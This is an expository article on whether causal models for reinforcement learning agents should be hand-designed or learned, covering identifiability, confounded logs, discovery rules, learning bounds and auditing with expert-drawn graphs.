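# Hand-designed versus learned causal models in reinforcement learning: auditability and the discovery of structure

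## Causal models of a decision problem and who supplies their parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. A causal model of that problem specifies which variables directly affect which others, and by what rule. Engineers use causal models to help an agent plan, to train it on less experience, and to explain its actions to people. Some engineers write the model from their knowledge of the task, and others use an algorithm to infer it from the agent's recorded experience. Outsiders can read and dispute a hand-written model more easily, but a learned one may contain structure that nobody had thought of. Whether a designer must give up one of these advantages to get the other depends on what the person writes and what the algorithm learns.

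### The decision problem

Most work in the field describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six items: the possible states of the environment; the actions open to the agent; the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; the numerical reward the agent receives for taking an action in a state; the probabilities of the starting states; and a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

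For example, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, use Build-Marine, a task they adapted from a mini-game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train soldiers. The state consists of six numbers: workers, marines (the soldiers), barracks, supply depots, money and the game clock. At each step the agent picks one of five actions: build workers, marines, barracks, supply depots or nothing. It has 15 minutes and receives a reward of 1 for every new marine.

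Workers bring in money, which the agent spends on everything it builds. It needs at least one supply depot to build barracks, and barracks to produce marines. Depots also provide the supplies that workers and marines need, so the number of depots limits how many of each the agent can have. An agent that orders marines from the start therefore gets none, and the reward arrives several steps after the decisions that made it possible. An explanation of why the agent built a depot has to include the barracks it allows and the marines they produce, and a causal model is a way to store such explanations.

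### Variables, links and mechanisms

In this literature, "causal model" is short for "structural causal model". As Deng and colleagues define it, the model has endogenous variables, whose values it accounts for, and exogenous variables, which represent outside influences and supply the randomness. It also has a probability distribution over the exogenous variables and one structural equation, or mechanism, for each endogenous variable. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its outside influence. The causal graph contains the variables and an arrow, or link, from each direct cause to its effect, but not the equations.

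Build-Marine presents a snag at once. Workers bring in money and money buys workers, so the arrows would run in a circle, and the standard definitions do not allow circles. Yu and colleagues get round this with two copies of each variable, one for the current step and one for the next, and arrows that run only from the current step to the next. A person who knows the rules might then draw the following graph, with the direct causes after each colon:

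- Next workers: workers, money, depots, marines, action.
- Next money: money, workers, action.
- Next depots: depots, money, action.
- Next barracks: barracks, depots, money, action.
- Next marines: marines, workers, barracks, depots, money, action.
- Next clock: clock.

Marines and workers are each among the other's causes because they share the same supplies. With six state variables and one action on the left and six variables on the right, the graph could have 42 arrows, but it has 22. The 20 missing arrows are also assumptions, and rather strong ones, because each rules out any direct effect of one variable on another.

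The mechanisms add the quantities. The equation for barracks could add one to the current number if the action is "build barracks", there is at least one depot, and there is enough money, and otherwise leave the number unchanged. The next amount of money could equal the current amount, plus the number of workers times what each brings in, minus the price of whatever the agent builds, plus a random term for workers who happen to walk further. If the variables of the next step do not affect one another within that step, the probability of the whole next state is the product of the probabilities of the separate variables, each given its own direct causes. An analyst can therefore inspect or replace one factor and leave the others alone.

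Some causal links matter only under certain actions. For example, the number of barracks affects the number of new marines when the agent orders marines, but not when it orders a depot. The action influence model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents this by attaching each link to an action and giving each variable a separate equation for every action that affects it.

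*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the environment's full causal model, which includes every mechanism and outside influence, from the simpler diagram the agent uses. For Build-Marine, the game's code amounts to the full model. The list of arrows above is a diagram of that model and may be wrong.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Unlike even a good statistical summary, a causal model covers interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. For example, an observer who finds three barracks in a game of Build-Marine can be certain that there is also a depot, since the rules do not allow barracks without one. But if a programmer edits a new game to place three barracks on the map by hand, no depot appears. In the usual notation, P(depot | barracks = 3) is 1, while P(depot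 | do(barracks = 3)) equals the probability of a depot before the edit. In the model, the edit replaces the equation for barracks with the constant 3 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Deng and colleagues call this a hard intervention; a soft intervention alters the mechanism without fixing the value, as a change in the price of barracks would.

An agent's experience counts as a series of interventions only under certain conditions, which Kori and Russo (2026) spell out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. A prediction of the next state given an action gives the effect of that action only if nothing outside the model's variables influenced both the choice and the outcome, as when the agent chose at random. The data must also contain the action in the situations at issue. Suppose a policy reads the whole screen and switches to marines when the minerals are running out.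 Income drops soon afterwards. A model with no variable for the remaining minerals will overstate how much the switch reduces income, because the remaining minerals are a confounder that affects both the switch and the income.

Questions about what would have happened require still more causal knowledge. Suppose the agent built a depot and had six marines four steps later. To work out whether it would have had them if it had built workers instead, we have to hold fixed the chance events of that game and change only the one decision. Bareinboim and colleagues arrange these activities in three layers (seeing, doing and imagining) and place explanation in the third. Explaining why the agent did one thing and not another therefore requires the most demanding kind of causal knowledge, which a model that predicts well may still fail to supply.

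### Three choices in place of one

Choosing between a hand-designed and a learned causal model involves three decisions, because the variables, the links and the mechanisms can each be designed by hand or learned. Kori and Russo make a similar distinction between representation, structure and transition. They warn against two extremes, using an unstructured black box and assuming that the right variables and mechanisms are already available.

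The choice of variables receives the least attention of any part of a causal model, although it has the most influence on the result. StarCraft's programming interface supplies hundreds of variables, which Yu and colleagues cut to six by hand. Madumal and colleagues, whose agent fights an opponent in the same game, chose nine. According to the list in Puiutta and Veith's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the nine include the enemy's location and the buildings destroyed, but not money. Both selections are reasonable because the tasks differ. When an algorithm selects the variables from raw observations such as images, the task is called causal representation learning. Volodin (2021), in *CauseOccam*, notes that an image of CartPole, a standard pole-balancing exercise, has 720,000 variables, while four are enough to explain the motion.

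Once the variables are chosen, a person can draw the links between them, or an algorithm can infer the links from data, a task known as causal discovery. People who know a game well do not always draw the same links. In the StarCraft graph of Madumal and colleagues, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots, a link that the list above lacks. The link is reasonable because a worker has to build each depot, but the number of workers makes no difference as long as one is alive. The last step is to specify the mechanisms, which a person can write as rules or an algorithm can fit by regression.

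The order matters because each choice limits the next. If the designer leaves out supply depots, no method of causal discovery can return an arrow from depots to barracks, and the rule for barracks will seem to have unexplained exceptions. Conversely, a person probably could not draw sensible links between variables that an algorithm has invented and nobody has yet interpreted. So only a few of the eight possible combinations occur in practice.

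Five systems differ in how much of the causal model people specify and how much an algorithm learns. In the action influence model and the causal world model of Yu and colleagues, people choose the variables and an algorithm fits the mechanisms, but the two differ in who draws the links. (A world model predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts.) *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) divides the work as Yu and colleagues do but uses another method. Volodin leaves everything to the algorithm. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on people the most. Its system, SD-GWM, is a thorough attempt to have people declare a world model part by part, although it forecasts floods and river flow and has no reinforcement learning agent.

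| System | Who supplies the variables | Who supplies the links | Who supplies the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model, Madumal and colleagues | People | People | Algorithm (regression) |
| Causal world model, Yu and colleagues | People | Algorithm (independence tests) | Algorithm (neural networks) |
| CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues | People | Algorithm (estimated effects) | Algorithm (regression trees) |
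| CauseOccam, Volodin | Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| SD-GWM, Wang and colleagues | People | People | People, except for permitted parameters and a capped correction |

Where the table lists "algorithm", people still made some of the decisions. They chose the cut-off for including a link, which can affect the resulting graph. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at which a statistical dependence becomes an arrow, and they chose 0.15 for Build-Marine. Zhang and colleagues accept a link when at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects fall on the same side of zero.

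### What a causal graph may describe

The same causal graph can be read as describing the environment, the agent's behaviour, or the computation inside the agent's neural network. In a graph of the environment, the arrow from depots to barracks stands for a rule of the game, which holds for every agent, including one that never builds anything. In a graph of the agent's behaviour, an arrow from depots to the action would mean that the agent sometimes builds something else when it has more depots and everything else is the same. A graph of the network's computation describes which internal quantities produce the choice, for example whether some group of units encodes the number of depots and whether changing their activity changes the action.

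Evidence about a game, an agent's policy or the network's internal computation is not evidence about the other two. Two agents can play the same game with different policies. Two networks can also make the same choice in every state, one by looking up good moves in a stored table and the other by forecasting the number of marines, so observing their play cannot distinguish them.

When the action is not among the variables, it is easy to confuse the environment's rules with the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent stops buying workers once it has three barracks. In a record that contains only the counts, more barracks go with fewer new workers, and a discovery method may well draw an arrow between them. That arrow comes from the policy, not from a rule of the game, and it would vanish if somebody retrained the agent to play differently. Zhang and colleagues present their graphs as surrogates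 for the trained policy's behaviour in the games they collected, and they explicitly do not claim to recover its internal reasoning or neural computations.

Madumal and colleagues introduced the action influence model as an approximation of the environment's causal model, relative to the agent's actions. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the same kind of model as capturing causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. The procedure does not support this much stronger claim, because the agents are model-free, meaning that they learn a policy without learning a model of the environment, and the researchers fit the equations separately to recorded transitions. Yu and colleagues have a better case, because their policy in Build-Marine trains on experience that the causal model simulates. But the policy is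 still a separate function, and experiments would be needed to show what it has learned from the model. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produces the agent's behaviour, so an explanation based on a correct causal graph of the game can still be unfaithful.

### What an auditor does

A model is auditable if an outsider with no stake in it can read each assumption, find out who or what supplied it, and test it. This is more specific than calling a model transparent or interpretable, which people often do without saying what anyone could do with the model.

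In the graph of Build-Marine, the line for money shows next money depending only on current money, workers and the action. This line comes from a person's understanding of the rules. An auditor can test it by setting up two games with the same money and the same workers, one with a depot and one without, and ordering barracks in both. The order fails and costs nothing in the game without a depot, so the two games finish the step with different amounts of money. The line is therefore wrong to leave out depots. It also leaves out barracks and marines, which affect money because they help determine whether an order for marines goes through. Three of the 20 missing arrows should therefore be in the graph, and anyone who accepts the test can add them.

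This definition does not automatically favour the hand-designed model. A graph that an expert drew years ago without recording the reasons is readable, but nobody can trace its source. A learned link can be traced to a data set, a statistical test and a threshold, and an auditor can rerun the procedure. Learned mechanisms are harder to read, because a neural network's weights do not give a rule that a person can state, but an auditor can still compare the predictions with what happens. Wang and colleagues try to make models auditable at the design stage. Their SD-GWM logs what each component contributes at every step, and nobody may add a variable or reverse a link without an expert's approval. They also concede that being legible does not make a model causal. They say a simulated intervention can be interpreted causally only if the links have causal meaning, the modellers have dealt with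 the important confounders, and somebody could carry out the change.

Madumal and colleagues, who specify the causal graph by hand, list the need to do so as a weakness of their approach. Yu and colleagues, who learn the graph, say the same of their need for a predefined set of variables. Advocates of hand design claim that people can write down the direction of cause and effect far more easily than an agent can learn how its environment works, and that an outsider can trace an error in a hand-specified model to the part that produced it. Advocates of learning claim that an algorithm can learn structure from experience without an expert supplying it, and that the resulting model is still readable and predicts well enough to be useful.

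## What can be proved about learning causal structure from action

An algorithm can infer the links of a causal graph from an agent's experience only if the graph is identifiable, meaning that the experience and some stated assumptions together rule out every other graph. Whether a graph is identifiable depends largely on who or what chose the actions in the data and how much they could see.

### Several graphs for the same data

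Suppose somebody stops many games of Build-Marine at random moments and records only whether the player has a depot and whether the player has barracks. In 40 per cent of the games the player has neither, in 20 per cent only a depot, and in 40 per cent both. These figures fit a model in which depots affect barracks, with 60 per cent of players having a depot and two-thirds of those having barracks. They fit a model with the arrow reversed equally well, with 40 per cent of players having barracks, and all of those players and a third of the others having a depot. Stopping more games would make the percentages more precise but would not show which model is right. An intervention could distinguish them. If a programmer places barracks on the map by hand, the chance of finding a depot is 60 per cent under the first model and 100 per cent under the second.

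Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables, and passive data alone cannot tell such graphs apart. Take a graph with an arrow from depots to barracks and another from barracks to marines. It implies that, among players with the same number of barracks, the number of depots carries no information about the number of marines. The graph with both arrows reversed implies the same, and so does a graph in which barracks affect both of the others. The data look different only if both arrows point at barracks, because two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. (If a player has plenty of money and no barracks, a missing depot becomes the likely explanation.)

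Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. According to Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, determining the direction of an arrow between two variables requires either additional assumptions about the mechanisms or some data from a situation in which somebody changed one of the variables.

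### What time order and action add

The records of a reinforcement learning agent carry time stamps, and an effect cannot come before its cause. Schulte and Poupart point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) that next states and rewards can therefore be effects of earlier states and actions but not their causes. In Build-Marine, every arrow runs from one of the seven current variables to one of the six next ones, so no two graphs differ only in the direction of an arrow. Time order does not help with variables that change between the same two readings, for example when a recorder is too slow to show that the depot came first. It also does not rule out a common cause. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure precedes both.

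Interventions deal with both problems. If somebody sets a variable by tossing a coin, nothing else in the environment can have influenced its value, and whatever changes with it afterwards is its effect. A reinforcement learning agent, however, can set only its own action. It can order barracks but cannot place them on the map itself. Its choices directly test the arrows that start at the action, but they test the arrows between state variables only indirectly, through the variation they produce in variables such as depots and money. A hidden variable may still affect both of the variables that such an arrow connects.

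### A log in which helping looks harmful

Suppose a plant has an alarm that is on half the time. The operators act only when it is on, for instance by opening a relief valve. When the alarm is on, damage follows with probability 0.6 if they act and would follow with probability 0.9 if they did not. Damage never occurs when the alarm is off. The log records the operators' actions and the damage but not the alarm.

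| | Probability of damage in the log | Probability of damage if somebody forces the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Do not act | 0 | 0.45 |

The log contains damage only where the operators acted, so acting looks harmful. If the choice is forced, it no longer depends on the alarm, which is on in half the cases either way. Always acting then gives damage with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and never acting gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so acting prevents a third of the damage. Knowing the order of events doesn't correct the error, because the action does come before the damage. A model with no alarm, in which opening the valve causes damage with probability 0.6, fits the log perfectly.

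A longer log would not help either. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study agents that are built on large language models and work through separate modules, such as payment and delivery. They prove that if a predictor fits passive data as well as possible, its expected squared error under an intervention is at least the squared distance between its prediction and the true average outcome. In the plant, the true average outcome of a forced action is 0.3, so a prediction of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.30. Chance accounts for 0.21 of this. The remaining 0.09 is the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.3, which comes from the hidden alarm and stays however long the log grows. Song and Cai also show that, for linear mechanisms, each link on the way to a later variable multiplies the error, and the contributions of different paths may add up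 or cancel.

In Schulte and Poupart's example, a hockey player shoots if and only if he is healthy and close to the goal. A coach who cannot see the player's health observes that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders a shot regardless of health, the chance that it goes in is a quarter.

The argument that online learning avoids the problem rests on a short lemma. If an analyst holds fixed all the direct causes of an action, the probability of any outcome is the same whether the analyst observes the action or forces it. This is because the choice of action then carries no further information about anything that came before it, so cutting the arrows into the action changes nothing. An agent that learns online, by acting in the environment itself, can hold those causes fixed because it has access to every input on which it based its choice. An operator who learns on the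 job sees the alarm, tries leaving the valve shut once or twice while it is on, and discovers the 0.9. A learner that cannot see the alarm and opens the valve at random arrives at 0.30 and 0.45, and both learners are right about the choices open to them.

In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of the behaviour of someone else, who may have seen things the agent cannot. Schulte and Poupart conclude that the probability of an outcome given an observed action differs from its probability when the action is forced if the learning is offline, the record comes from a different policy, and part of the environment is hidden from the learner. The problem does not arise when both see the same things. Their example is AlphaGo, which first trained on games by human masters, since the whole board in Go is visible to everyone.

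Recording the alarm would only partly fix the log. The lemma applies only to choices that occur in the data, and the operators never left the valve shut while the alarm was on, so the log has no cases from which to estimate the 0.9. Causal knowledge from people can help with hidden confounders. Bareinboim and colleagues develop a graphical criterion for learning from offline data when such confounders may be present, but somebody has to supply the diagram. Anyone who has worked in the control room could quickly add the alarm to it, whereas no algorithm could infer that the alarm exists from a log that omits it.

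The online argument holds only if the causal model includes everything the policy responds to. Someone who fits a six-variable model to data from a policy that reads the whole screen has the same problem as the hockey coach, even though the agent gathered all the data itself. Choosing some actions at random removes the problem for those actions.

Even perfect experiments leave some causal questions unanswered. Schulte and Poupart distinguish what-if questions, about what another action would have led to, from hindsight questions, which also take into account what actually happened. Suppose the alarm was on, the operators opened the valve, and the damage occurred anyway. Given only the probabilities of damage, 0.6 with the valve open and 0.9 with it shut, the chance that it would also have occurred with the valve shut could be anywhere from 83 to 100 per cent. The exact figure depends on how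 often opening the valve causes damage that would not otherwise have happened. Online experience is enough to answer what-if questions, but answering hindsight questions requires knowing the mechanism itself, including how chance enters it.

### A rule for finding direct causes

When the variables are given and all the arrows run from the current step to the next, a current variable u (which may be the action) is a parent, or direct cause, of a next-step variable v exactly when v still depends on u with all the other current variables held fixed. To test the arrow from depots to barracks, one would compare steps that agree on workers, marines, barracks, money, clock and action but differ in depots. If the next number of barracks also differs, the arrow belongs in the graph.

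Yu and colleagues, whose system uses this rule, prove it under two explicit assumptions. The first is that the next variables are independent of one another given all the current ones, so nothing within a step links them. The second is causal faithfulness, which means every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow and not from a coincidence in the numbers. The setting also requires the current variables to include everything that affects the next ones. The two explicit assumptions together rule out arrows between next variables. Any indirect connection between u and v must pass through another current variable, so holding the other current variables fixed blocks it, and any dependence that remains must come from a direct arrow. The proof also shows that any two policies lead to the same parents, as long as the data from both are faithful.

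An ordinary choice of variables can violate faithfulness. Suppose a designer adds supply capacity to the six variables of Build-Marine, and every depot provides eight units of it. Holding capacity fixed also fixes the number of depots, so depots can make no further difference to barracks, and the same is true of capacity when depots are held fixed. The rule therefore drops both links, and the resulting graph shows barracks depending on neither. This does not contradict the theorem, because the data violate its second assumption, but the violation is not visible in the finished graph. A person who reads the list of variables can see that one of them is redundant. If capacity were only nearly a multiple of depots, the rule would work in principle, but the test would need a lot of data to detect the difference.

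The same thing happens when an agent always chooses the same action in the same state. Holding the state fixed then fixes the action, and the rule returns a graph in which the agent's actions affect nothing. A fully trained policy often behaves this way, so its records are a poor source for a causal graph unless somebody adds random actions.

Violating the other conditions produces extra arrows. If the list omits the minerals left on the map, the listed variables cannot explain why income falls as the game goes on, so the rule draws an arrow from the clock to money. If steps are long enough for a new worker to start mining before the step ends, depots affect money through the new workers, and the rule records this as a direct effect.

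Predictive accuracy does not reveal unnecessary arrows in a causal graph. Yu and colleagues prove that, with perfectly fitted mechanisms, a threshold that admits more parents never makes the average prediction worse. A designer who judges graphs only by their predictions therefore has no reason to prefer a sparse graph, even though it is the one people can read.

### How much experience it takes

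The dependence rule describes what happens with unlimited data. Song and Cai give a bound for limited data as part of CausalCompose, a system that looks for links between modules by acting on one and watching for a response in another. Their result is

N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (qr).

Here E is the number of true links in the graph, and δ is the risk, chosen in advance, of missing at least one of them. N is the number of trials each true link receives, where a trial is one opportunity to observe the link's effect. In each trial, the required intervention takes place with probability at least q, and if it does, the response is detected with probability at least r. The logarithm is natural.

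A trial reveals a given link with probability at least qr, and the system accepts a link after a single success. If the trials are independent, the chance that all N fail to reveal the link is at most (1 − qr)^N, which is no more than e^(−Nqr). With E links, the chance of missing at least one is at most E times this last bound, and setting that product equal to δ gives the formula.

With 10 links, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the bound requires 67 trials per link if the intervention takes place in a tenth of them (q = 0.1), and 6,623 if it takes place in one in a thousand (q = 0.001). Halving δ adds only about nine trials to the 67, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The required number of trials is large mainly when the agent rarely takes the action, and reward-seeking agents stop taking actions that do not bring reward. Yu and colleagues' algorithm found no link from workers to money in Build-Marine,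 which they attribute to the agent having explored building workers too little.

The bound covers missed links but not false ones. If one success is enough to add a link, every further trial is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a response. If coincidences occur in one trial out of a hundred, a false link has a 49 per cent chance of being in the graph after 67 trials and is almost certain to be there after 6,623. A stricter rule, such as requiring several successes, would reduce the number of false links, but the formula would have to be changed to fit it.

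Results on how efficiently such graphs can be learned predate the use of causal terms for them. A factored decision process is one whose state consists of separate variables, each with a limited number of parents. Twenty variables with two values each make 1,048,576 states, but if each variable has three parents among the other variables, a model needs only 160 rows of probabilities for each action. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) showed that an agent can take advantage of this smaller model if it is given the graph. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) removed the need for a given graph, but its algorithm still requires an upper limit on the number of parents. With a limit of three, there are 969 possible sets of three parents for each variable, which is manageable, but the number grows steeply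 as the limit rises. *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs without Knowledge of the Transition Function's In-Degree* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) removed the need for this limit in processes that keep revisiting their states.

These guarantees limit how long the agent earns noticeably less reward than it could. An agent can perform well even if its graph contains a few wrong arrows that do not affect its choices, so an auditor who wants the right graph needs more than these guarantees.

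### What a robust agent must have learned

Two further lines of proof assume an agent that already performs well and deduce what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that sees some variables, makes one decision and receives a numerical payoff, or utility. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The environment then undergoes local interventions, each of which changes the value of a variable by a rule that does not use the values of the others, such as fixing a temperature at 20 degrees or raising it by five. The theorem also allows mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random.

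If the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the causal graph over all the variables that affect the utility, along with their probabilities. This holds even for variables the agent cannot see. If the agent instead has regret of at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak links may be missing from the graph. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any of these changes.

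In the proof, an observer recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a cellar will flood and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Opening a certain valve makes the probability of a flood 0.8, and closing it makes the probability 0.6. The observer, who does not know these figures, tells the agent that somebody will open the valve and that, with probability 1 − q, the same person will also pump the cellar dry. The forecast "flood" is then right with probability 0.8q. As the observer raises q, the best forecast changes from "dry" to "flood" when 0.8q reaches 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 0.8. With the valve closed, the change comes at q = 0.833, which gives 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so the valve affects the flood. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may change its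 forecast slightly early or late. The observer then learns only that the first probability lies between 0.76 and 0.84, and would miss the effect of a valve that changed the risk by two percentage points.

An agent's policy depends on its training data and the assumptions built into its learning algorithm. The result therefore implies that if both are consistent with two different causal graphs, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all the changes on which the graphs disagree. So the limits on causal discovery also limit robustness, however large the neural network.

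Richens and Everitt require the agent to do well under interventions on every relevant variable of the environment, and to know or find out which change has occurred. The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables. The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that alters the spread of the outcomes but never their average. The most serious restriction for reinforcement learning is that the decision must not influence the variables on which the utility depends. Forecasting a flood meets this condition, but building a depot to get marines later does not. Richens and Everitt state that their theorems do not cover such tasks, although they expect the results can be extended.

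The result is perhaps less surprising given that an agent that responds correctly to every possible intervention is already answering a very large number of causal questions. But the proof also shows that answers about one decision are enough to reconstruct relations among variables that are not part of that decision.

### What a general agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of the environment. Their setting is closer to reinforcement learning, because actions now change the state. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the state in full, the transition probabilities stay constant, and every state can be reached from every other. Build-Marine fails the last condition, because its clock never runs backwards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then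 another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

Under these assumptions the policy determines the probability p of every transition, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

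The proof again uses forced choices. To estimate the probability p that an action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, an analyst offers the agent two goals and requires it to choose between them with its first move. Under either goal, the agent has to return to the state and repeat the action 100 times. The first goal is met if the outcome occurs at most k times, and the second if it occurs more than k times. If p is 0.3, the first goal is much easier for k = 40 and the second is much easier for k = 20. As k increases, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first somewhere near k = 30, and dividing the value of k at the switch by 100 gives an estimate of p.

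For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.07 at a depth of n = 101, and reducing it to 0.007 requires a depth of 10,001. The bound is larger relative to p for rare events. If p is 0.001, it is nearly five times p at n = 101, so an agent can be competent in this sense without having learned about an accident that happens once in a thousand tries. At a depth of 1 there is no guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

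They also tested a version of the procedure on simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests the assumption is stricter than it needs to be, at least in small environments.

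The original proof requires an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This is because exactly one of the two outcomes in the forced choice must occur, so an agent that picks a goal by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever p is, and its choices reveal nothing about p. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not master every goal of a given depth, because choices between just two sequences are enough.

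The model recovered in this way contains less causal information than the one in the earlier theorem. A transition table gives the probability of each next state after each action, which is enough to predict the effects of the agent's actions. But as Richens and colleagues explain, if two variables change within the same step and one affects the other, almost every such table is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between them. The agent can pursue any goal without knowing which direction is right, but it would need to know the direction if somebody intervened on one of the two variables. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

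### Why neither result makes the model legible

Both theorems show that someone who can query the agent at will could compute a model of the environment from its choices, but not that any part of the agent is that model. An agent that was just an enormous table of the right move for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions about general agents. An analyst could compute the transition probabilities from its choices, even though they are not written down anywhere inside it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model, for example in planning. An explanation drawn from the recovered model therefore need not be faithful to how the agent makes its choices.

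The analyst supplies the terms in which the recovered model is written. In the theorem about robust agents, the analyst starts with a list of variables and a way of intervening on each. In the theorem about general agents, the analyst starts with a list of states. If the six variables of Build-Marine had ten values each, the full transition table would have five trillion entries. Reducing that table to a readable graph requires dividing the state into variables such as workers and depots, and people chose that division. Neither theorem shows that an agent divides its environment in the same way.

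The recovery procedure still has some value for an auditor because it works on an agent whose inner workings are secret, and an outsider can repeat the questions and check the answers against the environment. The guarantee is harder to check because it depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible one. Near the switching point, even the best possible agent succeeds only about half the time, so an auditor who observes a 50 per cent success rate cannot tell whether the agent is excellent or choosing at random. To tell the difference, the auditor would already need to know the transition probabilities that the procedure was supposed to supply.

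## Tests of causal models drawn by experts

An algorithm cannot discover an alarm that is missing from the log, so someone who knows the plant has to add it to the causal graph. Drawing the graph by hand also helps auditors, because the designer can publish it before anyone sees the results, and critics can object to particular arrows. The arrows may still be wrong. Some research groups have checked what happens when an expert's graph contains errors, while others have shown only that a system built on the graph works.

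### Why write the structure down

The most developed argument for declaring the causal links comes from software testing. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) audits machine unlearning, the removal of a piece of information's influence from a model that has already learned from it. The audited models make predictions and do not act, so this is not reinforcement learning, but the question of who should supply the causal graph is the same.

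Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults from income, credit score, home address and commuting distance. A new policy forbids using the address, so engineers remove it from the inputs. If an applicant then moves house and has a longer commute, the model's prediction still changes, because commuting distance is still an input. Income also differs between neighbourhoods, but in this example only because something else affects both income and address, so moving does not change the applicant's income.

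An auditor who changes the address and holds every other input fixed finds no response and passes the model. An auditor who compares predictions across neighbourhoods blames the address for differences that come from income. The correct test changes the address and the commute together and leaves income unchanged. To construct it, the auditor has to know which variables the address affects. Mazhar and Galhotra point out that the two faulty tests also rest on causal assumptions. The first auditor assumes that the address affects no other input, and the second assumes that every association is an effect, but neither writes the assumption down so that others can challenge it. They conclude that the graph belongs in the test specification, which is a human-written statement of what the system must do that the test takes as given.

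In their procedure, a practitioner specifies the causal links and regression estimates the mechanisms. For each person in the test data, the program sets the forbidden feature to one value and then another, recalculates everything downstream of it, and records the difference between the model's two predictions. The average size of these differences measures the feature's remaining influence. The recalculation preserves each person's deviation from the regression's prediction. If the regression predicts a commute of 10 kilometres from the old address and 25 from the new one, an applicant who actually travels 12 keeps the extra 2 and gets a new commute of 27.

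Mazhar and Galhotra tried this on two standard test networks with published mechanisms, one about insurance with 27 variables and one about monitoring patients with 37. On each network they audited 60 models that still responded to the forbidden feature and 15 that did not, and the procedure classified all of them correctly. They had retrained 15 of the 60 without the feature's column, but variables downstream of the feature still carried 84 per cent of its influence on the insurance network and 93 per cent on the medical one. Tests that changed only the feature measured no influence in any of these retrained models. A correct graph was not enough by itself, because a standard statistical adjustment that used the same graph but compared population averages caught half of the 60 models on the insurance network and 2 per cent on the medical one.

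Because the graph shows each route, an auditor can also examine them one at a time. In one case that Mazhar and Galhotra constructed, two routes carried effects of +0.53 and −0.50 after retraining. The total was close to zero, so a test of the total effect that tolerated small values would have passed a model that still relied heavily on the feature.

An expert can draw a useful causal model without knowing every link. Nobody knows the true graph for the census data, so the model specified only an order (demographics, education, family status, employment, then working hours and capital) and let every variable affect all later ones. Under this model, sex kept an estimated 94 per cent of its influence on predicted income after the sex column was removed, because another column records whether the person is a husband or a wife.

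### What a wrong link costs

A false arrow leads to false alarms. When Mazhar and Galhotra added one from the forbidden feature to a variable that the clean models used, the procedure flagged 93 per cent of the clean models on the insurance network and 80 per cent on the medical one. People can correct this kind of error because the procedure also reports the path of the supposed influence. A statistical check of the suspect arrow against the data rejected every false arrow and wrongly rejected a true one in 3 per cent of cases. The check cannot detect an arrow that points the wrong way.

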